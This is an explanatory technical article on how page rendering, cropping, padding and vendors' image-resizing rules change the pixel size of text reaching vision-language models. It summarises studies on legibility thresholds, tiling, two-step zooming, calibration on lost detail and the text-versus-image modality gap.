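# How framing, cropping and resolution change what vision-language models read in images

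## How a page becomes the input of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read invoices, answer questions about charts, extract figures from scanned reports and find buttons on a screen. The best-known ones are Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and the GPT models from OpenAI, which run as online services. Others, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

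Before a vision-language model receives a page, a program turns the page into a grid of pixels, a user or developer decides how much of it to include, and the service that runs the model often shrinks the resulting image. These steps leave the wording of the page alone but change the numbers that the model works on. Lower resolution hardly matters for some questions, since a dog is still recognisable in a blurred photograph, but it can make a footnote unreadable. In *Native Visual Understanding*, Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that accepts images of any size. When they raised the resolution of its input, its scores climbed on benchmarks that depend on fine detail, such as questions about scanned documents and charts, and stayed almost flat on benchmarks about the general content of a picture.

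### From page to pixels

A PDF file usually stores a page as instructions for drawing each letter in a given font and size at a given position. Rasterising the page means carrying out those instructions on a grid of pixels. Whoever does this has to choose a resolution, usually given in dots per inch (DPI), the number of pixels along each inch of the page. A US Letter page measures 8.5 by 11 inches, so at 300 DPI it becomes an image of 2550 by 3300 pixels. At 150 DPI it has half as many pixels along each side and a quarter as many in all.

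Type is measured in points, with 72 points to the inch. Ten-point type at 300 DPI is about 42 pixels high, including space for the tails of letters like g and p. Cap height, the height of a capital letter in pixels, is a better measure of legibility. In common text fonts, it is about 70% of the point size, though this varies. At 300 DPI, capitals are therefore about 29 pixels high in 10-point text and 15 in a 5-point footnote. At 100 DPI, the footnote's capitals would be only about 5 pixels high, the minimum needed to show the three bars of an E and the two gaps between them.

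The next step is framing, which determines the canvas, the whole image that goes to the model, including any blank space. A full-page render keeps the margins, a crop cuts the image down to one region, and padding adds blank pixels around the content. The file format also matters. Anthropic's guide to image inputs, *Vision*, warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

A developer can also upload the PDF itself and let the vendor convert its pages to images. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* notes that users do not control the pixel dimensions in that case. Anthropic's *PDF support* and OpenAI's *File inputs* both describe extracting the text of each page and sending it to the model along with the page image. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google does the same with text embedded in PDFs. A model may therefore answer a question about an uploaded PDF correctly without using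 the page image, unless the file is a scan with no embedded text. To test what a model reads from pixels, a developer has to send images.

### Patches, visual tokens and the language model

A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder and a language model, connected by a small network. The encoder divides the image into patches, small squares of pixels that it treats as single units. A patch is typically 14 or 16 pixels on each side (Schild and de Melo, 2026, *Can't Find Waldo*). The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers mix information between the vectors, so each vector also comes to reflect the patch's surroundings. Some models then merge neighbouring patches. Qwen's encoder, for instance, uses 16-pixel patches and merges them in two-by-two blocks, so each merged vector represents 32 by 32 pixels.

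The connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Each converted vector is a visual token. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. No step picks out letters or lines. The patch boundaries do not follow the text, so the model has to recover the letters from patches that may contain half a letter or parts of several.

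Processing visual tokens takes computing time and money, and the tokens fill space that could otherwise hold text. Models and services therefore limit the number of tokens per image, and a large page has to fit within that limit.

### Fixed size, tiles and native resolution

Early VLMs had a fixed input size. LLaVA-1.5, an open research model, resamples every image to one small square. Niu and colleagues give 336 by 336 pixels as a typical size for such encoders. If the whole Letter page has to fit into that square, its 10-point capitals are 3 pixels high, too small for anyone to read. The fixed size does keep the input stable when the original grows by a few pixels. The token count and grid stay the same, each letter shrinks by a fraction of a percent, and text near the far edge shifts by about a pixel.

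Tiling gets more detail out of the same kind of encoder. The model cuts a large image into pieces, encodes each one separately, and usually adds a small overview of the whole image so that the language model can relate the pieces to each other. LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL and DeepSeek-VL2 all work this way. A few extra pixels usually change very little unless they cross a threshold that changes the arrangement of tiles. The rule OpenAI publishes for some older models, including GPT-4.1, shows how large the step can be. If an image's shorter side is over 768 pixels, the service scales the image down until that side is 768. It then counts the 512-pixel squares needed to cover the image and bills 170 tokens for each, plus a base of 85. An image of 768 by 1024 pixels needs four squares and is billed as 765 tokens, while an image one pixel taller needs six and is billed as 1,105. In models that tile,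 a step like this can also move the seams between tiles and change the scale of everything in the image, so a single pixel can switch a model to another visual configuration (its internal image size, tiling and token grid).

Native-resolution models, such as Qwen2-VL, Kimi-VL and Pixtral, keep the image's size and proportions instead of fitting it to a fixed square, so the number of tokens varies with the image's area. A few extra pixels along the right or bottom edge either fit into the last column or row of patches or add a new one, and the rest of the grid doesn't change. Extra pixels on the left or at the top shift every letter relative to the grid.

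An image keeps its native resolution only up to the token limit. Under Claude's documented rules for its older models, an image of 1092 by 1092 pixels makes exactly 39 by 39 patches, or 1,521 in all, and is not resized because the limit is 1,568. An image of 1093 by 1093 would need 1,600 patches, so the service scales it back to 1092 by 1092. This recalculates every pixel in the image, although no one could see the difference by eye.

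These designs overlap. Some models combine a high-resolution encoder with a low-resolution one. Gemini does not fit neatly into any category, and Google does not publish its internal design.

### The services' size rules

Vendors publish their rules in different units and omit different details. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models from four vendors and compared the token counts predicted by the rules with those the services reported. After they allowed for the prompt's text, the counts matched for every test image of printed codes that the services accepted. The table below combines their measurements with the vendors' documentation. Its last column applies each rule to the Letter page at 300 DPI.

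| Model and setting | Pixels per token | Limit for one image | Above the limit | Letter page, 2550 × 3300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 28 × 28 | 2,576 px per side and 4,784 tokens | Service shrinks the image | 1688 × 2184 |
| Earlier Claude models | 28 × 28 | 1,568 px per side and 1,568 tokens | Service shrinks the image | 952 × 1232 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | Not published | 280, 560, 1,120 (default) or 2,240 tokens | Token grid stays within the limit | Long side of about 2,300 px at the default (estimate for 3.8 Flash) |
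| GPT-6 Astra, "auto" (default) or "original" | 32 × 32 | 30,000 patches | API rejects the image | 2550 × 3300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 32 × 32 | 2,500 patches | Service shrinks the image | About 1380 × 1780 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 32 × 32 | 512 × 512 px | Service shrinks the image | About 395 × 512 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as hosted in the test | 32 × 32 | 16,384 tokens | Host shrinks the image | Full size, to within a few pixels |

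The Claude rows have two conditions, and Anthropic says the token limit determines the resizing for nearly all photos and screenshots. An A4 page scanned at 130 DPI measures 1075 by 1520 pixels. Both sides are within the older limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 2,145 tokens, which exceeds the token limit, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1307. It then pads the right and bottom edges up to the next multiple of 28. Developers can set an option that makes the API return an error instead of shrinking the image.

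Google's *Media resolution* gives token counts but no pixel sizes. Vohra and Xu measured the shape of the grid and found that at the "high" setting a 4:3 photo became 38 by 28 tokens regardless of its size. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash read smaller letters on large images than it could have if detail were lost in exact proportion to image size. It behaved as if the service shrank every large image to a fixed long side, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the default setting. Vohra and Xu caution that these estimates may be too high, because their baseline reading lies close to the smallest text in their test. The rules also changed between Gemini generations. The edition of *Media resolution* that still covers Gemini 2.5 lists 256 tokens for an image plus a procedure called "Pan & Scan", with about 2,048 tokens for the default.

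OpenAI has also changed its defaults. On GPT-5.4, "auto" meant "high". GPT-5.5 made it the same as "original", which allows 10,000 patches, more than the 8,320 the Letter page needs. A program that never specifies the detail setting would thus have sent the page's capitals at about 16 pixels high to GPT-5.4 and 29 pixels high to GPT-5.5. The names of the settings can also be misleading. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows 6,144 patches and "high" only 2,500, and by that rule the Letter page comes out slightly larger at "low". Vohra and Xu tested two newer models that OpenAI's guide does not list, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that both followed the rules for GPT-6 Astra.

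PDF uploads are processed differently from images. Gemini uses 1,120 tokens for an image by default but 560 for a PDF page. Google says quality on documents typically levels off at 560 tokens and a higher setting rarely improves text recognition. For OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, "auto" means "high" for a PDF page but full size for an image. The same page may therefore reach the same model at a lower resolution as a PDF than as an image, with the extracted text supplied to compensate.

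### A Letter page, worked through

When a token limit decides the size of the image, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the limit is T tokens of p by p pixels and that the original measures W by H. The resized image covers about T patches, so the service multiplies each side by roughly

p × √(T / (W × H)).

For the Letter page and Claude's current limit, the scale factor is 28 × √(4,784 / 8,415,000), or 0.67. The image must also fit a whole number of patches, and Anthropic's published code gives 1688 by 2184 pixels, a factor of 0.66. Capitals rendered 29 pixels high shrink to 19 pixels. Under the older limit of 1,568 tokens, the factor is 0.37 and they shrink to 11 pixels. A 28-pixel square then covers three or four letters and parts of two lines, compared with about two letters under the newer limit.

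With one-inch margins, the text block measures 6.5 by 9 inches, or 58.5 of the page's 93.5 square inches, so about 37% of that token budget goes to blank margins. Cropping them spreads the same number of tokens over a smaller area and enlarges the text by a factor of √(93.5 / 58.5), or about 1.26. Because of rounding to whole patches, the actual factor is slightly higher, at 1.27 under the current limit and 1.28 under the older one.

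| Cap height in pixels | Rendered at 300 DPI | Claude, 4,784 tokens: full page | Margins cropped | Claude, 1,568 tokens: full page | Margins cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point text | 29.2 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 10.9 | 13.9 |
| 5-point footnote | 14.6 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

The figures are only as accurate as the assumed cap height. Body text has more than enough pixels in every column, but the footnote on a full page under the older limit drops to about 5 pixels, within the range where reading begins to fail in tests on clean printed codes.

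Rendering the page at a higher DPI does not help here. If the DPI doubles, the letters double in size and the service shrinks them twice as much. A full Letter page reaches Claude's current models at about 199 pixels per inch at most, and the older ones at 112, regardless of the render's DPI. At 600 DPI, the page measures 5100 by 6600 pixels and needs 33,120 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so OpenAI's default setting rejects it. If a long document puts more than 20 images in one request, Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to each and advises keeping both sides to 3,000 pixels. A Letter page at 300 DPI exceeds that recommendation because it is 3,300 pixels tall.

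A tighter crop changes the result again. A strip containing only the footnotes, 6.5 inches wide and 1 inch high, measures 1950 by 300 pixels at 300 DPI. That fits Claude's current limits, so the footnote capitals keep their full height of 14.6 pixels. On the older models, the limit on the long side, rather than the token limit, reduces the strip to 1568 pixels across. The capitals end up nearly 12 pixels high, more than twice their height when the model receives the full page. DPI matters again on the current models, because a strip this small leaves room for a finer render.

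### What a change of framing alters

Cropping most obviously changes the number of pixels per letter, but only if the full image exceeds a size limit and has to be shrunk. In the example above, cropping the margins enlarges the text for Claude. It doesn't change the size of the letters for GPT-6 Astra at its default setting, because the full page already fits. Padding can shrink the text. If the page already exceeds a limit, placing it on a blank canvas twice as wide and twice as high halves the size of the letters.

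Letters can also move on the patch grid while their size stays the same. At 150 DPI, the Letter page measures 1275 by 1650 pixels and fits Claude's current limits without resizing. Cropping one inch from each side doesn't change the size of the text. But an inch is 150 pixels, or five 28-pixel patches plus 10 pixels, so every letter shifts by 10 pixels relative to the grid. A letter that lay inside one patch may now straddle two. Cropping 140 pixels from the left and top, exactly five patches, would have kept the text aligned. Schild and de Melo list such shifts as a possible source of error unrelated to how much information the image contains.

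The same crop also removes blank paper around the text. At 150 DPI, it reduces the page from 2,714 visual tokens to 1,715, so the language model has about a thousand fewer blank tokens to process. Such tokens may cause what Schild and de Melo call attention dilution. The model weighs tokens against each other when it composes an answer, and many empty ones can draw weight away from the few that matter. A crop that removes more than the margins may also cut off content, such as a column heading, the unit on an axis or the sentence that a footnote qualifies. Anthropic advises users not to crop out key visual context just to enlarge the text.

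An ordinary crop of a large page changes the size of the letters, their position on the grid and their surroundings at the same time. If the model's answer also changes, the crop alone cannot show which of these changes caused it.

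## Tests of commercial services: how small text can be before it is lost

The services' size rules determine how many pixels a letter has when it reaches the model. Vohra and Xu measured how many the model needs to read it, using an "eye exam" modelled on an optometrist's letter chart. They tested two models each from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), and the open Qwen3.8-27B. The same models then answered 601 questions about small details in large photos. All ran at a low reasoning level, so the results may understate what they can do with more time.

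### The eye exam

Each test image shows a random five-character code, printed in black on a small white label against a plain grey background. The codes use 22 letters and digits and leave out look-alikes such as O and 0, so a blind guess gets a whole code right about once in five million tries. A thick red ring around the label stays visible after any shrinking, so the model hardly has to search for the code before reading it.

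Vohra and Xu used ten cap heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, and four canvas sizes, from 1024 by 768 to 8000 by 6000 pixels. They used 20 codes for each combination, so each model received 800 images at each setting. An answer counted as correct only if all five characters were right. They sent a tenth of the images twice, and between 84% and 100% of the repeated readings gave the same code.

For each canvas, an S-shaped curve was fitted to the share of codes the model read correctly at each cap height. The readable size is the cap height at which this curve crosses 50%. This threshold is lenient, because if errors on a code's five characters are independent, a model at its readable size gets about 87% of characters right, which is too few to read an invoice number reliably.

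| Readable size in original pixels, by long side of the canvas | 1024 | 2048 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, current limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, "high" | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
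| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "low" | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "ultra high" | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, "high" | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "auto" (default) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, every model could read capitals of 6 pixels or less. From the smallest canvas to the largest, the size Sonnet needed rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels, and the size Gemini 3.8 Flash needed rose from 4.2 to 13.2. OpenAI's "auto" setting keeps images at full size, so Sol's readable size hardly changed until the service rejected the largest canvas. At that setting, Luna and Sol also misread some of the large codes, and no S-shaped curve fitted three of the combinations. The table gives a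 range for the one involving Sol.

Vohra and Xu used these curves to predict the size of the smallest readable capitals in a photo of 7680 by 4320 pixels. At default settings, the predicted size is 10 pixels for Qwen (a loose estimate), 11 for Sonnet, and 13 for Haiku and both Gemini models.

### Measuring letters in tokens

Vohra and Xu tested whether shrinking, the obvious reason for the growth, is the only one. If it is, two letters that cover the same fraction of a visual token should be equally easy to read, whatever canvas they came from. They required cap height in received tokens to predict the readings better than cap height in original pixels by at least 10 points of AIC, a standard score that weighs a curve's fit against its complexity. They also required the readable sizes from the different canvases, converted to tokens, to agree within 25%.

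The token scale did better in every case where a service shrinks images, by 39 to 358 points. Haiku met both conditions under both of Claude's limits, and Luna met them at "high". Sonnet under both limits and Sol at "high" came close, and their largest readable size in tokens was 25% to 40% above the smallest. The results for Sol at "high" and for Haiku under the current limit were borderline, and a different smoothing constant in the curve fit would have changed whether they passed.

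The agreement is clearer when the height of the capitals is measured after any shrinking. Claude's current limit reduces the 8000-pixel canvas to about 2,212 pixels across, which reduces Haiku's 14.4 pixels to 4.0 and Sonnet's 12.0 to 3.3. On the smallest canvas, which Claude does not shrink, the two models needed 4.7 and 4.2 pixels. Sonnet therefore read half of the codes when their capitals had been reduced to just over 3 pixels high, although drawing an E cleanly takes five rows of pixels. Shrinking turns sharp edges into shades of grey, which presumably preserve some of the shape.

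Comparing Claude's older and current limits tests more directly whether shrinking explains the loss of small text. On the two largest canvases, only the token limit matters, and the current limit leaves 1.74 times as many pixels along each side as the older one. If shrinking is the whole explanation, the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit. The ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the 4096-pixel canvas, where Sonnet's 95% interval excludes 1.74. The documented resize therefore predicts the difference between the limits well on very large images but overstates it on moderately large ones.

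Gemini failed the test of agreement between canvases because its smallest readable letter height, measured in tokens, varied with canvas size. At "high", Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters down to 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 on the largest. This is consistent with the service shrinking large images to a fixed long side, which Vohra and Xu estimate at about 1,300 pixels for "low" and 3,100 to 3,400 for "ultra high". A developer who knows only Gemini's token count will underestimate what the model can read.

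Qwen is the real exception, because shrinking cannot explain its results. Its host passes on the three smaller canvases at full size, so the letters arrive at the same size on each, yet the smallest readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The code and its label stay the same while the canvas around them grows from 768 tokens to 12,288, nearly all of them plain grey. A large canvas does not have this effect on every model. At "auto", Sol also received all three at full size and could still read capitals of 6 pixels or less on each.

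### Other estimates of the smallest legible size

Other work from 2026 gives higher figures, mostly for harder tasks or worse images. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Visible Pixel*, placed letters, shapes and small objects of 4 to 48 pixels on canvases of 448 by 448 pixels, which none of these services would shrink. Recognition levelled off at around 12 pixels. This is compatible with the smaller readable size, because models get half the codes right at that size and approach their best at around 12 pixels. Questions that required counting the targets, ordering them or relating their positions stayed difficult at larger sizes too.

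Tang and Shin (2026) found in *Hawkeye* that models' reading deteriorates at about 5 pixels on clean digital text, close to the eye exam's figure, but at about 20 pixels in real footage. Participants filmed food packaging, books and other printed objects on their phones while walking backwards. Over a clip, the median text height fell from 28 pixels to 11, and the footage also had motion blur, poor focus and compression artefacts. Each model had one attempt, without zooming or step-by-step reasoning. These results suggest that letters in a page photographed by hand may need to be several times as large, in pixels, as those in a page rendered from a PDF.

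### Questions about large photos

For the second part of their study, Vohra and Xu took multiple-choice questions from three public benchmarks. They used 191 questions from V\*Bench about small objects in everyday scenes, 150 from HR-Bench 8K, and 260 from MME-RealWorld, half of them on remote sensing images and half on monitoring footage. They added an option to each question saying that the image does not show enough detail to tell. They counted a question as wrong if the service chose this option or rejected the image.

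The models received each photo whole and also in pieces. For the tiled version, the researchers sent a reduced overview of the photo, followed by a grid of tiles cut from the original. The grid was 3 by 3 for photos at least 4,000 pixels on the long side and 2 by 2 for smaller ones, and neighbouring tiles overlapped by a tenth. In the two-step zoom, the model first gave the four edges of a box around the region it needed. In a second call, it received the overview and that region, cut from the original with a margin on every side.

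| Accuracy on 601 questions (%) | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini, with gains on every set of questions. The gain was largest on remote sensing, where Sonnet rose from 60.0% to 80.8%. Setting Gemini to "ultra high" instead added 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash, less than half as much as tiles.

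Sol's jump from 50.7% to 83.7% has a different cause. OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photos, including 144 of the 150 from HR-Bench, because they needed more than 30,000 patches. Sol scored 79.0% on the 386 photos that the service accepted. A rejection is easy to notice because the API returns an error instead of an answer, whereas a service that shrinks an image usually does so silently. Sending a rejected image at "high" gets it accepted, as OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* illustrates with an image of 6000 by 6000 pixels, but detail is lost. Vohra and Xu predict that at "high" OpenAI's models need capitals of 14 to 16 pixels on an 8K photo. Sending the photo as tiles avoids both the rejection and the loss of detail.

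Counting both calls, the two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling with up to nine tiles. It scored highest on Gemini, although its lead over tiling was within the margin of error. It beat tiling by 4.5 points on Luna but scored 2.5 points lower than tiling on Sonnet. The method depends on the model's ability to locate the right area before seeing it clearly. Flash-Lite returned a usable box for 87% of the questions and Flash for 96%. In the remaining cases, the second call sent the whole photo.

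Undoing the shrinking explains only part of the gain from tiles. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photos that Claude shrank, they added 16.8 and 17.2. Vohra and Xu believe that tiles also help because a small object fills more of each image. They asked each model each question only once per method, so their intervals reflect the choice of questions but not the variation between repeated calls.

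### Answers when the detail is lost

Lost details would matter little if a model's answers always stated when a detail could not be seen. To measure how often they do, Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. In most of these cases the whole photo had probably lost the detail, although some are due to chance. Between 8 and 37 answers per model showed the opposite pattern, right with the whole photo but wrong with tiles.

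The Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail" about equally often, in 49% to 57% of the lost-detail cases. The models were also asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and answers rated 70 or more counted as confident. Haiku gave confident wrong answers in only 9% of the lost-detail cases and Sonnet in 5%, compared with 48% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 43% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Apart from "not enough detail", all of the Gemini models' wrong answers in these cases were confident.

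The same models behaved differently on printed codes. When the text was less than half the readable size, no model read a single code correctly, and hardly any claimed to. Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence for 98% of these images, but they were confident that the code was unreadable. If a program stored only the confidence score, these failures would look like reliable readings. Vohra and Xu attribute much of Gemini's overconfidence on photos to the format, since a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess, unlike a random code. By that reasoning, a form with tick boxes or a short list of expected values would be riskier to read than a serial number, but the study did not test forms.

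### Why a size check before the call failed

An agent that knew in advance which photos would lose their details could send the others whole and save tokens. Vohra and Xu built a check that predicts this from the size of the image, the service's resizing rule and the model's readable size. It assumes that the relevant detail is 16 pixels tall, roughly the height of small but normal text, and calculates whether it would still be readable after resizing. If not, it tries a higher setting, then tiles, then the two-step zoom.

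For Claude and Gemini, the check sent at least 96% of the photos whole and scored 11 to 14 points lower than tiling. Even on an 8K photo, the readable sizes it used for these models at default settings were no more than about 14 pixels, so a 16-pixel detail nearly always passed. The check did better for OpenAI's models, but only because it tiled the photos that the service would have rejected.

Assuming a smaller detail helps somewhat. At 8 pixels, the check recovered about half of the gain from tiles on both Claude models and Flash-Lite, and a quarter on Flash. The larger problem is that the readable size is based on reading half of a set of isolated codes, which is far easier than recognising an object in a busy scene and answering a question about it. The targets marked in V\*Bench have a median shorter side of 36 pixels, more than twice the size the check assumed, yet tiles still raised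 accuracy there by 8 to 18 points.

With Claude, the model's reply was a better guide to when tiles were needed than any of these calculations. An agent that first sends the whole photo, then sends tiles only if Claude says it cannot tell or gives a confidence under 70, reached 72.4% with Haiku and 82.9% with Sonnet. Both scores are within 1.4 points of tiling every photo, and the agent used only 62% to 70% of the image tokens. With Gemini, the same procedure scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below tiling every photo, because Gemini flags fewer of the lost details in its replies.

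### The amount of content in one image

The gain from tiles on photos that Claude had received in full suggests that something besides pixel count limits these models. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, tested two causes separately. They showed 12 models an example of a symbol and an image, often an architectural drawing, and asked for the centre of every copy of the symbol. Their first quantity is the number of visual tokens that a symbol spans on each side:

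S = m × s / t,

where m is the symbol's size in original pixels, s is the scale factor from all resizing, and t is the side of a token in received pixels. Take a drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels and a limit of 2,500 tokens of 32 pixels each. A 74-pixel symbol arrives about 13 pixels wide, so S is 0.40. The second quantity is load, meaning how much the model has to search and report in one call.

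On simple test images, the S at which models found half the symbols ranged from 1.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to below 0.25 for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the lowest figures are extrapolated. These thresholds quickly go out of date. Gemini 4 receives the same number of tokens per image as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it needed an S of only 0.29 to reach 90% on both recall (the share of symbols found) and precision (the share of reports that were correct), while Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 0.76.

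Load affects recall and detection even when S stays the same. The open model Qwen3-VL found every symbol when there were two and 22% when there were 96. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image without shrinking them, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77% to 47%, although half of the packed images held no more than about four targets. Cutting ordinary photos into four tiles without enlarging them helped both GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 detect small objects. The same effect probably explains what happened on the photos that Claude received in full, where the tiles enlarged nothing but each image contained less to search.

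Cutting an image into tiles can also do harm. One common method first rescales a drawing so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide. On a small drawing with 142-pixel symbols, this shrinks the content, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 100% to 75%. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting cannot lower expected recall if no tile reaches the model at a smaller scale than the whole image would have, and neighbouring tiles overlap by at least one object. The proof assumes that more tokens per object and less surrounding content never hurt on average.

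That assumption held in their tests except when OpenAI's models received images larger than the study's standard size. GPT-5.6 had an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 0.33 on full drawing sheets in high-resolution mode, compared with 0.89 on versions reduced to 1,600 pixels. Full resolution is therefore not always the safest choice. OpenAI's models also misread large codes at "auto" in the eye exam, which may be a milder case of the same problem.

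For small targets, Shi and colleagues recommend an S of at least 1.5, or 42 received pixels for Claude and 48 for OpenAI's models. That is about ten times the readable size of a printed code. The two figures describe different tasks, since in the eye exam a red ring marks the text and the model only has to read it.

A document page lies somewhere between these tasks. Its text is clean, but the model has to find the relevant line among many. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes an experiment with 150 short excerpts from novels and 150 that were more than three times as long, all pasted onto blank canvases of the same size. The characters were equally large in both groups after resizing, but the model recognised the short texts and failed on the long ones. Claude's current models receive the footnote capitals on a full Letter page at 9.7 pixels, about twice the size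 at which a single code is readable. The eye exam cannot show whether that is enough on a page with thousands of other characters.

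## Rendering experiments: the same text at other sizes, fonts and colours

The codes in the eye exam test only whether a model can make out letters. Other studies also test whether it can answer questions about what it has read. They take questions with known answers, draw each one as an image in several sizes, fonts or colours without changing the wording, and count the correct answers. Most also give the model the same questions as ordinary text, and the difference in accuracy between the two versions is the modality gap. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

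### The modality gap

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for more than 30 models on 1,500 questions. Two thirds of the questions refer to a picture, such as a photo or a diagram, and the rest are text only. For the image version, the researchers drew the question as a separate image and left the picture unchanged, so the words could not cover anything in it.

| Accuracy (%) | Question as text | Question as image | Gap in points |
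|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2 | 64.1 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3 | 50.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1 | 52.3 | 6.8 |

A larger model or a better score on text does not guarantee a small gap. InternVL3.5 lost more at 241 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and the small MiMo model lost almost nothing.

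To see how much of the gap comes from misread letters, Liu and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the images and gave the models its output as text. With the best of three programs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.0% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.9%, which closed about half of Qwen's gap and three quarters of InternVL's. With Tesseract, an older program, both models did far worse than when they read the images themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that reading is a key bottleneck. But the software may correct reading errors, and it also turns the question back into text. If a model reasons less carefully about images, a transcript would raise its score even if the model had read every letter correctly.

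The gap also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on the 500 text-only questions in VISTA-Bench, which come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of only 1.4 points when GPT-5.2 was given the full MMLU as images. The two studies used different questions, renderings and prompts, so a gap measured in one setup is a poor guide to how the model will do in another.

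### Shortened reasoning on image input

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of questions and found the largest gaps between text and image accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They drew each problem in black on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the problems as text and 30.7% as images.

Poor reading does not explain this drop. When the researchers asked the model to transcribe each image and then gave it the transcript as text, it solved 94.8% of the problems. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, solved 94.9% when the image contained both the problem and the instructions, but only 4.5% when the instructions came as text next to an image of the same problem. It could read the problems, so something else in the format of the request made it fail.

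The models wrote much less when the question was an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, and Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23. The 618 may be an error, because Sun and colleagues give the same figure for a single worked example. In that example, a hiker on a 12-mile trail has covered 6 miles in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the problem as text, the model worked out that the whole hike must take 3 hours, which leaves 1 hour for the last 6 miles, and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it showed no working and answered 12.

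The researchers then classified 4,195 wrong answers by type, with GPT-5.2 proposing categories and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact, but the shares alone can't establish that. A model that makes twice as many errors on images, with the same share of reasoning errors, also makes twice as many reasoning errors.

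A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B GSM8K training problems as text, kept its worked solutions that had correct answers, and trained it to produce the same working from images of the problems. This method, called self-distillation, took about two hours on one GPU and raised accuracy on images from 30.7% to 92.7%. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the information the model needed from the image must already have been reaching the language model. Training on GSM8K also helped with other questions, raising InternVL3-8B's accuracy on images of MMLU questions from 33.9% to 68.0%.

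When Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder and froze the language model, accuracy on images still rose to 85.3%. Changing how the model encodes the image can thus fix most of the problem too, so the fault may not lie in the language model alone. They describe their evidence as not fully causal, and each training result comes from a single run.

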